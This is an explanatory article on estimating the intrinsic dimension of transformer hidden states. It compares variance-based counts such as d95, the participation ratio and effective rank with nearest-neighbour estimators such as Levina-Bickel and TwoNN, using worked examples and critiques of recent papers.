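# Measuring the intrinsic dimension of transformer hidden states, and how the choice of estimator changes the answer

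## Hidden states, trajectories and the different things called dimension

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns every piece of text into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, which is a point in a space with that many axes. The points a model produces may lie close to a sheet or a curve within that space, and then far fewer numbers would be enough to locate each one. Researchers call that smaller count the intrinsic dimension, and they estimate it to learn how a model organises what it computes.

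Different methods can give very different estimates. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of Meta's open-weight models, as it began work on maths problems. One method gave 501 dimensions, while another gave between 15 and 25 on a random subsample of the same vectors. The methods count different things, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different picture from a reader who saw only the other.

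### From text to a matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. It equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

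A hidden state is the residual stream for one token position after a given layer. Its number of coordinates, the hidden width $D$, is the same at every layer. $D$ is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. This rules out measurements that depend on the choice of coordinates, such as counting how many of the 4,096 coordinates are large. Rotation does not change the distances between points or the spread of a cloud along its longest directions, and the common estimators of dimension all rely on one or the other.

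A researcher runs texts through the model, picks a layer, keeps $N$ hidden states and stacks them as the rows of an $N$ by $D$ matrix, which is the point cloud. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used samples of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long. They kept only the state of each sequence's final token, so each sample gave them a 10,000 by 4,096 matrix at every layer. They chose the final token because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so no earlier token's state can reflect the whole sequence. The model also predicts the next token from the final token's state.

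Shuffling the rows does not change a dimension estimate, even if they were originally consecutive steps of an argument.

### Why measure it

One reason to measure the dimension of hidden states is compression. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with a hidden width of 1,024. After each layer they kept only the $K$ directions along which the states varied most. With $K = 256$, the model's predictions stayed close to the originals, with a divergence about a tenth of that between predictions for unrelated inputs. The model still needs all 1,024 dimensions over its full depth, because the important directions rotate gradually from layer to layer.

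Other researchers compare layers. Cheng and colleagues found a marked rise and fall in dimension with depth. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) found that dimension rises and falls in earlier layers for closed-class words (such as "the" and "of") than for open-class words such as nouns. Researchers also track dimension during training. Cheng and colleagues saw it grow over the course of training in Pythia, a model with public training checkpoints, and *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) follows it through 100 passes over the training data in an image transformer.

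The most ambitious use of these dimension estimates is to diagnose reasoning. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded models' hidden states during text generation and often estimated their dimension to be below ten. But models with lower estimates did not reliably reason better, and the diagnostic score they proposed combines dimension with two other quantities.

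### Three objects under one name

An experiment's hidden states form an array of vectors indexed by prompt, token position and layer. Papers on "trajectories" take different slices of this array.

A token trajectory is the sequence of hidden states at one layer, taken token by token for a single prompt. Anderson starts from the final-layer state of the prompt's last token and adds one state for each token the model generates, up to 512. Ma and colleagues build similar trajectories at every layer.

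A layer trajectory follows the hidden state of one token in a fixed prompt up through the layers. Sarfati and colleagues call this a line of thought, and in GPT-2 medium it consists of 24 successive hidden states of the last token, one after each layer. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) instead follows the average state of all the tokens in the prompt, from the initial embedding to the last layer.

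The third cut fixes the layer and takes one state from each prompt, as Cheng and colleagues did. No path connects these points, but such a cloud also appears in work on trajectories, because a researcher may collect the starting points of many trajectories and measure the dimension of that set.

The dimension of a token trajectory describes how varied a model's states are while it writes one answer. For a cloud with one state per prompt, the dimension describes how many ways prompts differ from one another at that layer. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a model could start every legal question from nearly the same state and then range widely in each answer. A layer trajectory is the path of a single computation through the depth of the network, and its dimension is limited by the number of points on the path. Once the mean is subtracted, $N$ points span at most $N-1$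 directions, so a path of 24 points can never need more than 23. The figure of 256 from Sarfati and colleagues comes from comparing thousands of last-token states with one another, layer by layer, so it is not the dimension of any single trajectory.

Some studies combine different kinds of variation in one set of hidden states. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 grade-school maths questions, giving at most 1,500 states per layer. A state's nearest neighbour may be the next token of the same answer or a similar point in a different answer, so the estimate mixes variation within answers with variation between them. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) steps from sentence to sentence rather than token to token, and finds that 40 directions account for about half the variance. In *Transformer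 Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) pool across layers. They record Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at 64 points, two per layer, and put the states from all texts into one matrix, so variation between texts and changes between layers are measured together.

### Variance and principal components

The simplest way to count the dimensions of a cloud of points is to count the straight directions in which it spreads. The points $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ in a plane illustrate this method. Their mean is the origin.

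Variance is the average squared distance from the mean along some direction. Along the horizontal axis it is $(9+9+1+1)/4 = 5$, and along the vertical axis it is also 5. Covariance is the average product of the two coordinates, here $(9+9-1-1)/4 = 4$. It is positive because points far to the right tend to be high up as well. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

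The cloud has equal variance along the two original axes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the points sit at $3\sqrt2$, $-3\sqrt2$, 0 and 0 along the rising diagonal, so the variance in that direction is 9. The variance along the falling diagonal is 1, and the covariance between the new coordinates is zero. The two diagonals are the principal components, which are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that the matrix scales without turning. The variances 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. The total variance is still 10, but the first component now accounts for 90% of it.

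This cloud has two dimensions if every point must fit exactly, one if 80% of the variance is enough, and two again if the threshold is 95%. The count works the same way for real hidden states, except that there are up to 4,096 eigenvalues to sort and add up. The count at 95% is called d95, and Anderson used it to get the figure of 501.

### Intrinsic and linear dimension

Principal components are straight directions, so they cannot follow data that curves. Neuroscientists met this problem when they began recording from large populations of neurons, and Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish quantities that their field had conflated. The ambient dimension is the number of axes, which for a transformer is the hidden width. The embedding dimension, or linear dimension, is the number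 of straight directions needed to capture the data or a chosen share of it. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can locate every point. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single angle locates every point on it. Its linear dimension is 2 if it is flat and may be 3 or more if it is warped.

A helix makes the difference easy to calculate. Let

$$x(s) = (\cos 2\pi s,\ \sin 2\pi s,\ s),$$

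where $s$ counts the turns. One number fixes the position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. No plane contains the curve, so the linear dimension is 3.

The count at 95% of the variance changes with the number of turns. If points are spread evenly over $n$ turns, each of the two circular coordinates has variance $1/2$, while the height has variance $n^2/12$. With one turn, the height adds little variance, two components hold about 97% of the total, and d95 is 2. With four turns, all three components are needed to reach 95%, so d95 is 3. With sixteen turns, the helix is so long and thin that one component holds more than 95%, and d95 falls to 1. This matches the intrinsic dimension only by coincidence, because d95 reflects the proportions of the shape. A long thin ribbon would also give 1, although its intrinsic dimension is 2.

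Nothing stops a curve from bending through far more than three directions. Take

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos 50t,\ \sin 50t).$$

The curve closes on itself as $t$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$. Each of its 100 coordinates has variance $1/2$ and no two are correlated, so the variance is the same in every direction. The linear dimension is 100 and d95 is 95, but the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

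Language models contain milder versions of such curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, a task that requires the model to keep track of the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay on a twisting curve, much like a helix when seen in its first three principal components, and six components held 95% of the variance. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the exercise at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three components held 96.8%. The variable is the same in both models and takes one number to describe, yet one curve needs about twice as many straight directions as the other. (Averaging flatters the picture,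 since it removes most of what else the vectors encode. Individual tokens scatter around the curve.)

Gurnee and colleagues give good reasons to think that the model uses the extra directions beyond the intrinsic dimension. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need vectors of very different lengths. A curve avoids that, and it also lets attention heads rotate the curve for the current count against the curve for the line width, which is how the model detects that the end of the line is near. When the researchers deleted the subspace that contains the curve, the model's predictions got worse mainly where a line break came next. Todd and colleagues deleted their three components and saw line-breaking errors rise sharply, whereas deleting three random directions had almost no effect. These results fit Jazayeri and Ostojic's proposal about brains that intrinsic dimension reflects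 which variables the activity encodes, and embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them.

### Local or global, true or estimated

Intrinsic dimension is a local property. A small patch of a sphere's surface looks like a flat sheet, so the surface has intrinsic dimension 2, although its linear dimension is 3. Intrinsic dimension can also vary within an object. A sheet of paper with a thread hanging from one corner has dimension 2 on the sheet and 1 along the thread, so any single number for the whole object is a compromise. Linear dimension is usually global, computed over the entire point cloud, but it can also be measured locally by finding the principal components of a small neighbourhood. Whether a measurement is local or global is therefore a separate question from whether it is intrinsic or linear.

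Anderson uses "global" and "local" in another sense. Global d95 describes the starting states, one per prompt, while local d95 describes the states within a single token trajectory and is reported as the median over trajectories. Both count linear dimensions, and the states in one trajectory may lie far apart, so local d95 is not local in the geometric sense. Anderson treats the ratio between the two as a measure of how tangled the geometry is, but it compares two different selections of hidden states.

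Researchers also never observe the shape itself. They have a finite set of points, and an estimator infers what shape they might have come from. Noise complicates this inference by making the helix resemble a coil of thick wire. At distances smaller than the wire's thickness, the coil looks three-dimensional. At somewhat larger distances it looks like a curve. Beyond the gap between turns, a point's neighbours include points from the next turn, so the coil looks more like the surface of a tube. Cheng and colleagues warn that noise causes errors at small scales and curvature causes them at large ones, and they look for a range of scales over which the estimate is stable. Jazayeri and Ostojic add that most methods appear to overestimate both kinds of dimension when the data are noisy.

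We can check a dimension estimate for a helix against the helix's formula, but we have no such formula for hidden states. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak estimates of about 19 to 22 in six models whose hidden widths range from 768 to 2,048. The estimates may be this close because of something about language models, or because the estimator returns roughly this value for any sufficiently complicated cloud of that many points, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

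## Counting directions of variance: d95 and related measures

The sorted eigenvalues of a cloud's covariance matrix form its spectrum, which d95 reduces to a single integer. Several other measures also summarize the spectrum, and for the same cloud, the largest value from these measures can be 400 times the smallest.

### Computing d95

The input is a point cloud $X$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns.

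1. Subtract the mean of each column, so that the cloud is centred on the origin.
2. Take the singular value decomposition $X = USV^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and the diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$.
3. Square the singular values and divide each square by their sum. Since $\sigma_i^2$ is $N$ times the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the factor $N$ cancels and the result is the share of variance along component $i$:

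$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

4. Add up the shares from the largest down, and report the first index at which the running total reaches 0.95:

$$d_{95} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ge 0.95\Big\}$$

The four-point cloud from the previous section has singular values of 6 and 2. Their squares, 36 and 4, give the 90% and 10% shares of variance found there. Using the unsquared values would give 75% and 25%. d95 is 2 in both cases, but on a large matrix this mistake can raise it by a thousand.

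A centred cloud has at most $r$ non-zero singular values, where $r$ is the smaller of $N-1$ and $D$. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which measures hidden states with one point per example, describes this limit as a finite-sample ceiling on any dimension computed from the spectrum. The shares of variance are in descending order, so the first 95% of them hold at least 95% of the variance, and d95 cannot exceed $0.95\,r$ rounded up. This makes d95 at most 475 with 500 prompts, for any model and hidden width, and at most 3,892 with unlimited prompts and a hidden width of 4,096.

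### A slowly decaying spectrum

Suppose a cloud in 4,096 dimensions has eigenvalues proportional to $1/k$, so the second component has half the variance of the first and the third has one third. The sum of the first $k$ terms is about $\ln k + 0.577$, so the total for all 4,096 is 8.895. Reaching 95% of the total requires $\ln k + 0.577 \approx 8.450$, which gives $k = 2{,}626$. The same calculation gives 1,683 components for 90% and 3,748 for 99%.

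The count is so sensitive to the threshold because the running total of variance grows only with the logarithm of $k$. Each additional percentage point of variance multiplies the number of components by about 1.09. Raising the threshold from 50% to 51% increases the count from 48 to 52, but raising it from 95% to 96% increases it from 2,626 to 2,870. Near the 95% threshold, each component holds less than 0.005% of the variance, so adding one percentage point takes hundreds of components.

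If the eigenvalues fall more steeply, as $1/k^2$, the counts at 90%, 95% and 99% are 6, 12 and 60. The 99% count is still ten times the 90% count, but anyone reading these three numbers would conclude that the cloud is low-dimensional. The counts in the $1/k$ case don't support such a simple description. The spectrum has no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, and the choice of 95% largely determines the answer.

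### Counts without a threshold

The participation ratio avoids choosing a cut-off by weighting every component according to its size:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly 10. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix to 11 but hardly moves the participation ratio. (Computed from too few points it comes out too low, which is the bias that Chun and colleagues set out to correct.)

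The participation ratio also takes little compute, because it can be calculated without finding eigenvalues. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives the equivalent form $\mathrm{Tr}(C)^2/\mathrm{Tr}(C^2)$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix. The numerator is the square of the sum of the diagonal entries, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all the entries. For the four-point cloud, this is $10^2/(25+25+16+16) \approx 1.22$.

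For the $1/k$ spectrum the participation ratio is $8.895^2/1.645$, or about 48, which is less than a fiftieth of d95. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the leading components, up to the participation ratio, typically hold 70–80% of the variance. Here the first 48 hold only 50%. This share evidently depends on the shape of the spectrum, so the 70–80% figure shouldn't be used to convert one measure into the other.

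A second soft count, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where the $p_i$ are shares that sum to 1. Equal shares over $n$ directions again give exactly $n$. Two versions go by this name. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) uses Roy and Vetterli's original 2007 definition, which takes shares of the singular values, $\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) uses shares of the eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values. Squaring makes the large directions larger relative to the small ones, so the second version is lower. On the $1/k$ spectrum, the original definition gives about 3,140 and the eigenvalue version about 430.

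The newest member of the group is the Patnaik-Pearson dimension, from Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*. It applies the participation formula to the singular values of the centred matrix without squaring them first:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

For the $1/k$ spectrum this is about 1,800. This spectrum is a boundary case in Hadfield's theory. For random singular values whose distribution has a power-law tail, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension stays a fixed fraction of $D$ as $D$ grows if the tail is lighter than that of the $1/k$ spectrum. If the tail is equally heavy or heavier, the fraction shrinks to zero.

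Hadfield presents the Patnaik-Pearson dimension as an intrinsic dimension and derives it from TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The derivation starts with a Gaussian cloud in which coordinate $k$ has standard deviation $s_k$, so the squared distance between two points is a sum of squared normal variables with weights proportional to $s_k^2$. Patnaik's approximation replaces a sum of this kind, with weights $a_k$, by a scaled chi-squared variable with $(\sum a_k)^2/\sum a_k^2$ degrees of freedom, and Hadfield argues that TwoNN should return roughly that number. But he then sets $a_k = s_k$, when the weights should be $s_k^2$. With the squared weights, the same argument gives the ordinary participation ratio. The Patnaik-Pearson dimension is still usable as a summary of a spectrum, but its claimed link to nearest-neighbour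 distances is weak. For 1,000 points in a plane, it gives 1.51 and TwoNN gives 1.94, which leads Hadfield to suggest that it is a global measure and TwoNN a local one.

Most of these measures belong to one family. For a positive number $q$ other than 1, define

$$n_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Setting $q=2$ gives the participation ratio, $q=\tfrac12$ gives the Patnaik-Pearson dimension, and the limit $q\to1$ gives the effective rank based on eigenvalue shares. The value approaches the rank as $q$ goes to 0, and it approaches the stable rank, $1/p_1$, as $q$ goes to infinity. The stable rank depends only on the share of the largest component. The value never rises as $q$ increases, so these five measures have the same order for every cloud. Only d95, which uses a hard threshold, and Roy and Vetterli's version of the effective rank fall outside the family.

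| Measure | Value for eigenvalues $1/k$, $D = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|
| Stable rank | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 48 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue shares | 430 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 1,683 |
| Patnaik-Pearson dimension | 1,800 |
| Components for 95% of variance (d95) | 2,626 |
| Effective rank, singular-value shares | 3,140 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 3,748 |
| Rank | 4,096 |

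Real hidden states can produce a similar spread. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained a small recurrent language model that carries one state vector of width 2,496 from token to token, instead of using a transformer's stack of layers. For 16,000 of these vectors, the stable rank was 40 and the participation ratio was 398, but it took 1,131 directions to account for 90% of the variance and 2,099 to account for 99%. Wang emphasises that the state is not confined to a small subspace. The last two numbers fairly support this, but a reader who saw only the stable rank might well have concluded the opposite.

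### What preparing the data does to the count

Rotating the cloud changes none of these numbers. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then $XQ = US(Q^{\top}V)^{\top}$, which has the same singular values in $S$ and differs only in the directions of the principal components. Hadfield proves this property for the Patnaik-Pearson dimension, and the same proof works for anything computed from singular values alone. Multiplying the whole cloud by a single number also leaves the results unchanged, because the factor cancels in the shares, but other common steps do change them.

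Computing d95 requires centring the states by column, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean over all the states. Without centring, the first direction mostly points from the origin to the middle of the cloud. Wang's states have a typical length of 132 and their mean has a length of 107, so the mean accounts for about 65% of the average squared length. That direction would supply about 65 of the 95 percentage points needed, and the other directions would have to supply only 30 of the remaining 35. At most 1,132 directions would then be enough, whereas the centred d95 is between 1,131 and 2,099. Chun and colleagues point out that subtracting each row's own mean, which averages over the coordinates of one state, gives a different quantity, generally with a different value.

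**Scaling each vector to unit length.** Variance weights every point by its squared distance from the mean, so a few very long vectors can determine the result. If one state of length 200 is added to a thousand states of length 1, it accounts for more than 97% of the variance, and d95 is 1 however the other thousand are arranged. After scaling, all states have the same length and differ only in direction. This can raise d95, but it can also lower it, because points spread along a ray from the origin collapse to a single point.

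Pythia-160M, a small open transformer, comes close to the extreme case. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the share of centred variance along the first principal component for 65,705 states from 88 articles. This share is 10% after the first layer, between 92% and 93% across four middle layers, and 64% after the last. The model's final normalisation, which rescales each vector separately before the model predicts a token, reduces it to 6%. In untrained copies of the model, the first component never accounts for more than about 5%.

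This makes d95 hard to interpret in the middle layers. Where the first component holds 93.3% of the variance, the other components need to supply only another 1.7 points to reach 95%, which is about a quarter of the variance they hold. A fall in d95 between two layers could therefore mean that the states have become simpler, or only that the variance along one direction has grown, as happens when a few coordinates take extreme values.

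**Standardising each coordinate** means dividing its column by its standard deviation, so that all $D$ coordinates have variance 1. This often raises d95 because it gives more weight to coordinates that barely vary. In Wang's model the standard deviations run from 1.05 to 11.3, so standardising would raise the variance of the least variable coordinate more than a hundredfold relative to the most variable. The result also depends on the choice of axes. In the four-point cloud, both coordinates have variance 5, so standardising leaves the shares at 90% and 10%. If we first rotate the cloud by 45 degrees, the coordinates have variances 9 and 1, and standardising makes the shares 50% and 50%. At a threshold of 80%, the count is 1 without the rotation and 2 with it. Because a transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, two models that behave identically could get different counts after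 standardising.

Preparation matters even more when the cloud combines states from several layers. *PRISM* (2026) centres each layer's states separately and divides them by one number per layer before fitting principal components to all layers together. These steps don't change the d95 of any single layer, but they keep the layers with the longest vectors from dominating the combined spectrum.

### When the code computes only part of the spectrum

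A full decomposition of a large matrix is slow, so programs often compute only the first $m$ components. The resulting d95 is correct if those components hold at least 95% of the variance; otherwise, the program may return a wrong value without an error message.

Take the $1/k$ spectrum and $m = 500$. The first 500 components hold 76% of the variance, so the running total never reaches 0.95. A common way to find the crossing point in Python is NumPy's `searchsorted` function, which returns the position at which 0.95 would fit into the sorted list of running totals. Positions count from zero, so programmers add 1. When every entry is below 0.95, the function returns the position just past the end, which is 500, and the program reports a dimension of 501. The true value is 2,626. Any other cloud that fails to reach the threshold would also get 501, so two very different clouds would look exactly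 alike. (Anderson's value of 501 appears for three of the eight combinations of model and subject, although Anderson mentions no limit on the number of components when defining d95.)

Another common idiom fails in the opposite direction. It marks each running total as true if it has reached 0.95 and false if not, then uses `argmax` to find the position of the first maximum. If no total reaches 0.95, every entry is false, so `argmax` returns zero and the reported dimension is 1.

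A third version of the mistake is harder to notice. The program divides by the variance of the 500 components it has computed instead of the variance of the whole cloud. The running total then ends at exactly 1, so the search succeeds and the program reports a plausible number, 356. Soft counts have the same problem. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* standardises a network's hidden activity, fits 64 components, and computes the participation ratio and effective rank within those 64, so neither can exceed 64. On the $1/k$ spectrum, the same truncation would cut the participation ratio from 48 to 14 and the effective rank from 430 to 29.

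This safeguard takes little computation, because the total variance is the sum of the column variances and requires no decomposition. Comparing that total with the variance of the computed components shows how much is missing. If the first 500 components account for only 0.76 of the total variance, the correct value to report for d95 is "more than 500".

### Variance and use

Even a correct d95 describes only how much the states vary in each direction. The model's output may depend on a direction with very little variance and not on one with large variance. Testing this requires removing directions and seeing how the output changes.

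Mehendale and Chopra did this in a study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. They took 14 small one-layer transformers that had grokked the addition of two numbers modulo 97, truncated one matrix at a time to its leading singular directions, and found the fewest directions that preserved 99% of the accuracy on unseen examples. They compared that number with the number of directions that hold 95% and 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. Most of the matrices contain weights, but one contains the activations inside the MLP, which they centred first. The averages for five of the matrices are as follows.

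| Matrix | 95% of squares | 99% of squares | Fewest that keep accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 8.8 | 30.4 | 7.7 |
| Attention values | 18.5 | 24.3 | 10.9 |
| MLP input weights | 13.1 | 18.1 | 13.0 |
| Output (unembedding) weights | 10.3 | 23.8 | 8.8 |
| MLP activations | 14.4 | 23.6 | 17.2 |

The 95% count is close to the accuracy count for three of these matrices, but it is 70% too high for the attention values and somewhat too low for the activations, so it can err in either direction. The 99% count is too high for every matrix, and for the embedding it is four times the accuracy count. The embedding's accuracy count makes sense because the embedding represents numbers with about four frequencies, each of which takes a cosine and a sine, so about eight directions should be enough. The 22 or so directions between the embedding's 95% and 99% counts make almost no difference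 to accuracy.

The leading directions carry the computation in these networks. Random subspaces of the same size preserved at most 12.5% accuracy in the transformer. However, the number of directions a network appears to use depends on the test. In a second architecture, an MLP with 128 hidden units trained to match its targets by squared error, the number of directions needed for accuracy fell from 110 to 65 between training steps 12,500 and 20,000. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, and over the same period the typical margin between the correct output and the largest incorrect output more than quadrupled, so Mehendale and Chopra could delete more directions before any answer changed. The number of directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10% of their original values was about 122 both before the network generalised and at step 20,000.

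The network was still sensitive to noise in the directions it could do without. At the end of training, the researchers added noise to the MLP's hidden layer with 30% of the length of the original vector. Noise within the subspace that accuracy required left accuracy at 92%, while equally strong noise in the remaining directions lowered it to 71%.

### A case where the count recovers known structure

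In one recent experiment, the right answer for d95 was known in advance. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token is one of 432 arbitrary symbols and encodes the outputs of all five processes, so the symbols don't explicitly show that there are five. To predict the next token as well as possible, a model must keep track of what the earlier tokens imply about each process.

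There are two natural ways to store this information. The information about each process is a vector of three numbers with a fixed total, so it has two free dimensions. A factored representation gives each of the five processes its own two dimensions, for a total of 10. A joint representation has a coordinate for each combination of the processes' states, so it has $3^5 = 243$ coordinates and 242 free dimensions. Shai and colleagues calculated that 95% of the variance in the joint geometry would lie in 135 dimensions. The predictions to compare with a measured d95 were therefore 10 for the factored representation and 135 for the joint one.

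At the start of training, the hidden states needed about 100 components to explain 95% of the variance. The count then fell below 10 before settling at 11. The main model's hidden width was only 120, so the count could never have reached 135, and this result alone would not prove that the transformer is biased toward the factored form. But models of width 480, which had room for the full joint representation, gave qualitatively similar results. Other measurements were also consistent with the factored form. Linear regression recovered the expected geometry of all five processes from the hidden states, and the leading two components for each process became nearly orthogonal to those of the others.

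The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones. This creates correlations between what a model should believe about different processes, so the factored form is no longer adequate. The count still fell to about 10 within the first few hundred training steps. When more tokens were replaced, it then rose slowly as the models began to represent the correlations.

d95 works well in the clean experiment because the predicted spectrum has ten substantial directions and then almost nothing, unlike the gradual decline of the $1/k$ case. It works less neatly in other networks. Shai and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks matched the prediction at small widths, with 10 components for 95% of the variance, but that the drop in the spectrum became more gradual as the networks grew wider. Even for a perfect joint representation, with no noise and no training error, d95 would be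 135 against a true linear dimension of 242, because the variance is spread unevenly.

As long as the processes remain independent given the observed tokens, the points of the joint representation lie on a curved surface within its 242 dimensions. Ten numbers are enough to locate any point on that surface, so its intrinsic dimension is 10, the same as for the factored representation. An ideal estimator of intrinsic dimension would therefore return 10 for both representations, while d95, a linear count, would differ between them by more than a hundred.

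## Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

An estimator of intrinsic dimension has to work on patches so small that a curved surface looks flat. It can do this without a description of the surface by using the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. In general, the number of points within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, however many coordinates the surrounding space has.

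In 20 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about a million, so no realistic collection of hidden states is large enough to measure growth over that range. But increasing the radius by 3.5% doubles the number of neighbours, and estimators infer the dimension from differences in distance of about this size.

### The Levina-Bickel estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) estimates the dimension as the value of $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Many papers call this estimator MLE.

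Let $T_1 \le T_2 \le \dots \le T_k$ be the distances from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Levina and Bickel assume that points fall independently and that their density is constant within the ball around $x$ that reaches the $k$-th neighbour. The expected number of points within distance $t$ of $x$ is then $\rho V_d t^d$, where $\rho$ is the density and $V_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1.

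Given $T_k$, the $k-1$ nearer neighbours are uniformly distributed in the ball of radius $T_k$. A smaller ball of radius $t$ has a fraction $(t/T_k)^d$ of the volume, so each of them lies within distance $t$ with that probability. Both $\rho$ and $V_d$ cancel, so we don't need to know the density.

Now let $s = \ln(T_k/T)$, where $T$ is the distance to one of these neighbours. The probability that $s$ exceeds some value $a$ is $e^{-da}$, so $s$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The log-likelihood of all $k-1$ values is

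$$(k-1)\ln d - d\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the estimate at $x$:

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The density may vary across the cloud as long as it is nearly constant within each ball. If it falls in all directions from $x$, the outer part of the ball contains too few points and the estimate is too low. The surface must also be nearly flat within each ball, because the formula uses straight-line distances instead of distances along the surface.

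An estimate from a single point is imprecise. Levina and Bickel give its variance as roughly $d^2/(k-3)$, so with $k = 20$ neighbours and a true dimension of $d = 20$, the standard deviation is about 5. They average the estimates over all the points and over every $k$ from 10 to 20. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) instead uses the estimates for individual language-model representations, so the differences between them must be large enough to detect despite this variance.

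One of Levina and Bickel's simulations shows how the neighbour-based estimate differs from a count of principal components. They drew points from a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud and raised the correlation between its coordinates, which stretches the cloud along one direction. By a correlation of 0.94, that direction holds more than 95% of the variance, so d95 has fallen from 5 to 1. The neighbour-based estimate stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. Where it began to fall depended on the number of points, because 100 points from a very thin cloud look like a line, while 2,000 fill out the space around the line.

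### TwoNN: two distances per point

The assumption of constant density is easier to satisfy in a smaller neighbourhood. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

Let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour can lie anywhere in the ball of that radius with equal probability. The ratio exceeds a value $m$ when the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre, and the probability of this is $m^{-d}$. The cumulative distribution and the density are therefore

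$$F(\mu) = 1-\mu^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent $d$, and the logarithm of the ratio has mean $1/d$. If we treat the ratios from $N$ points as independent, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}.$$

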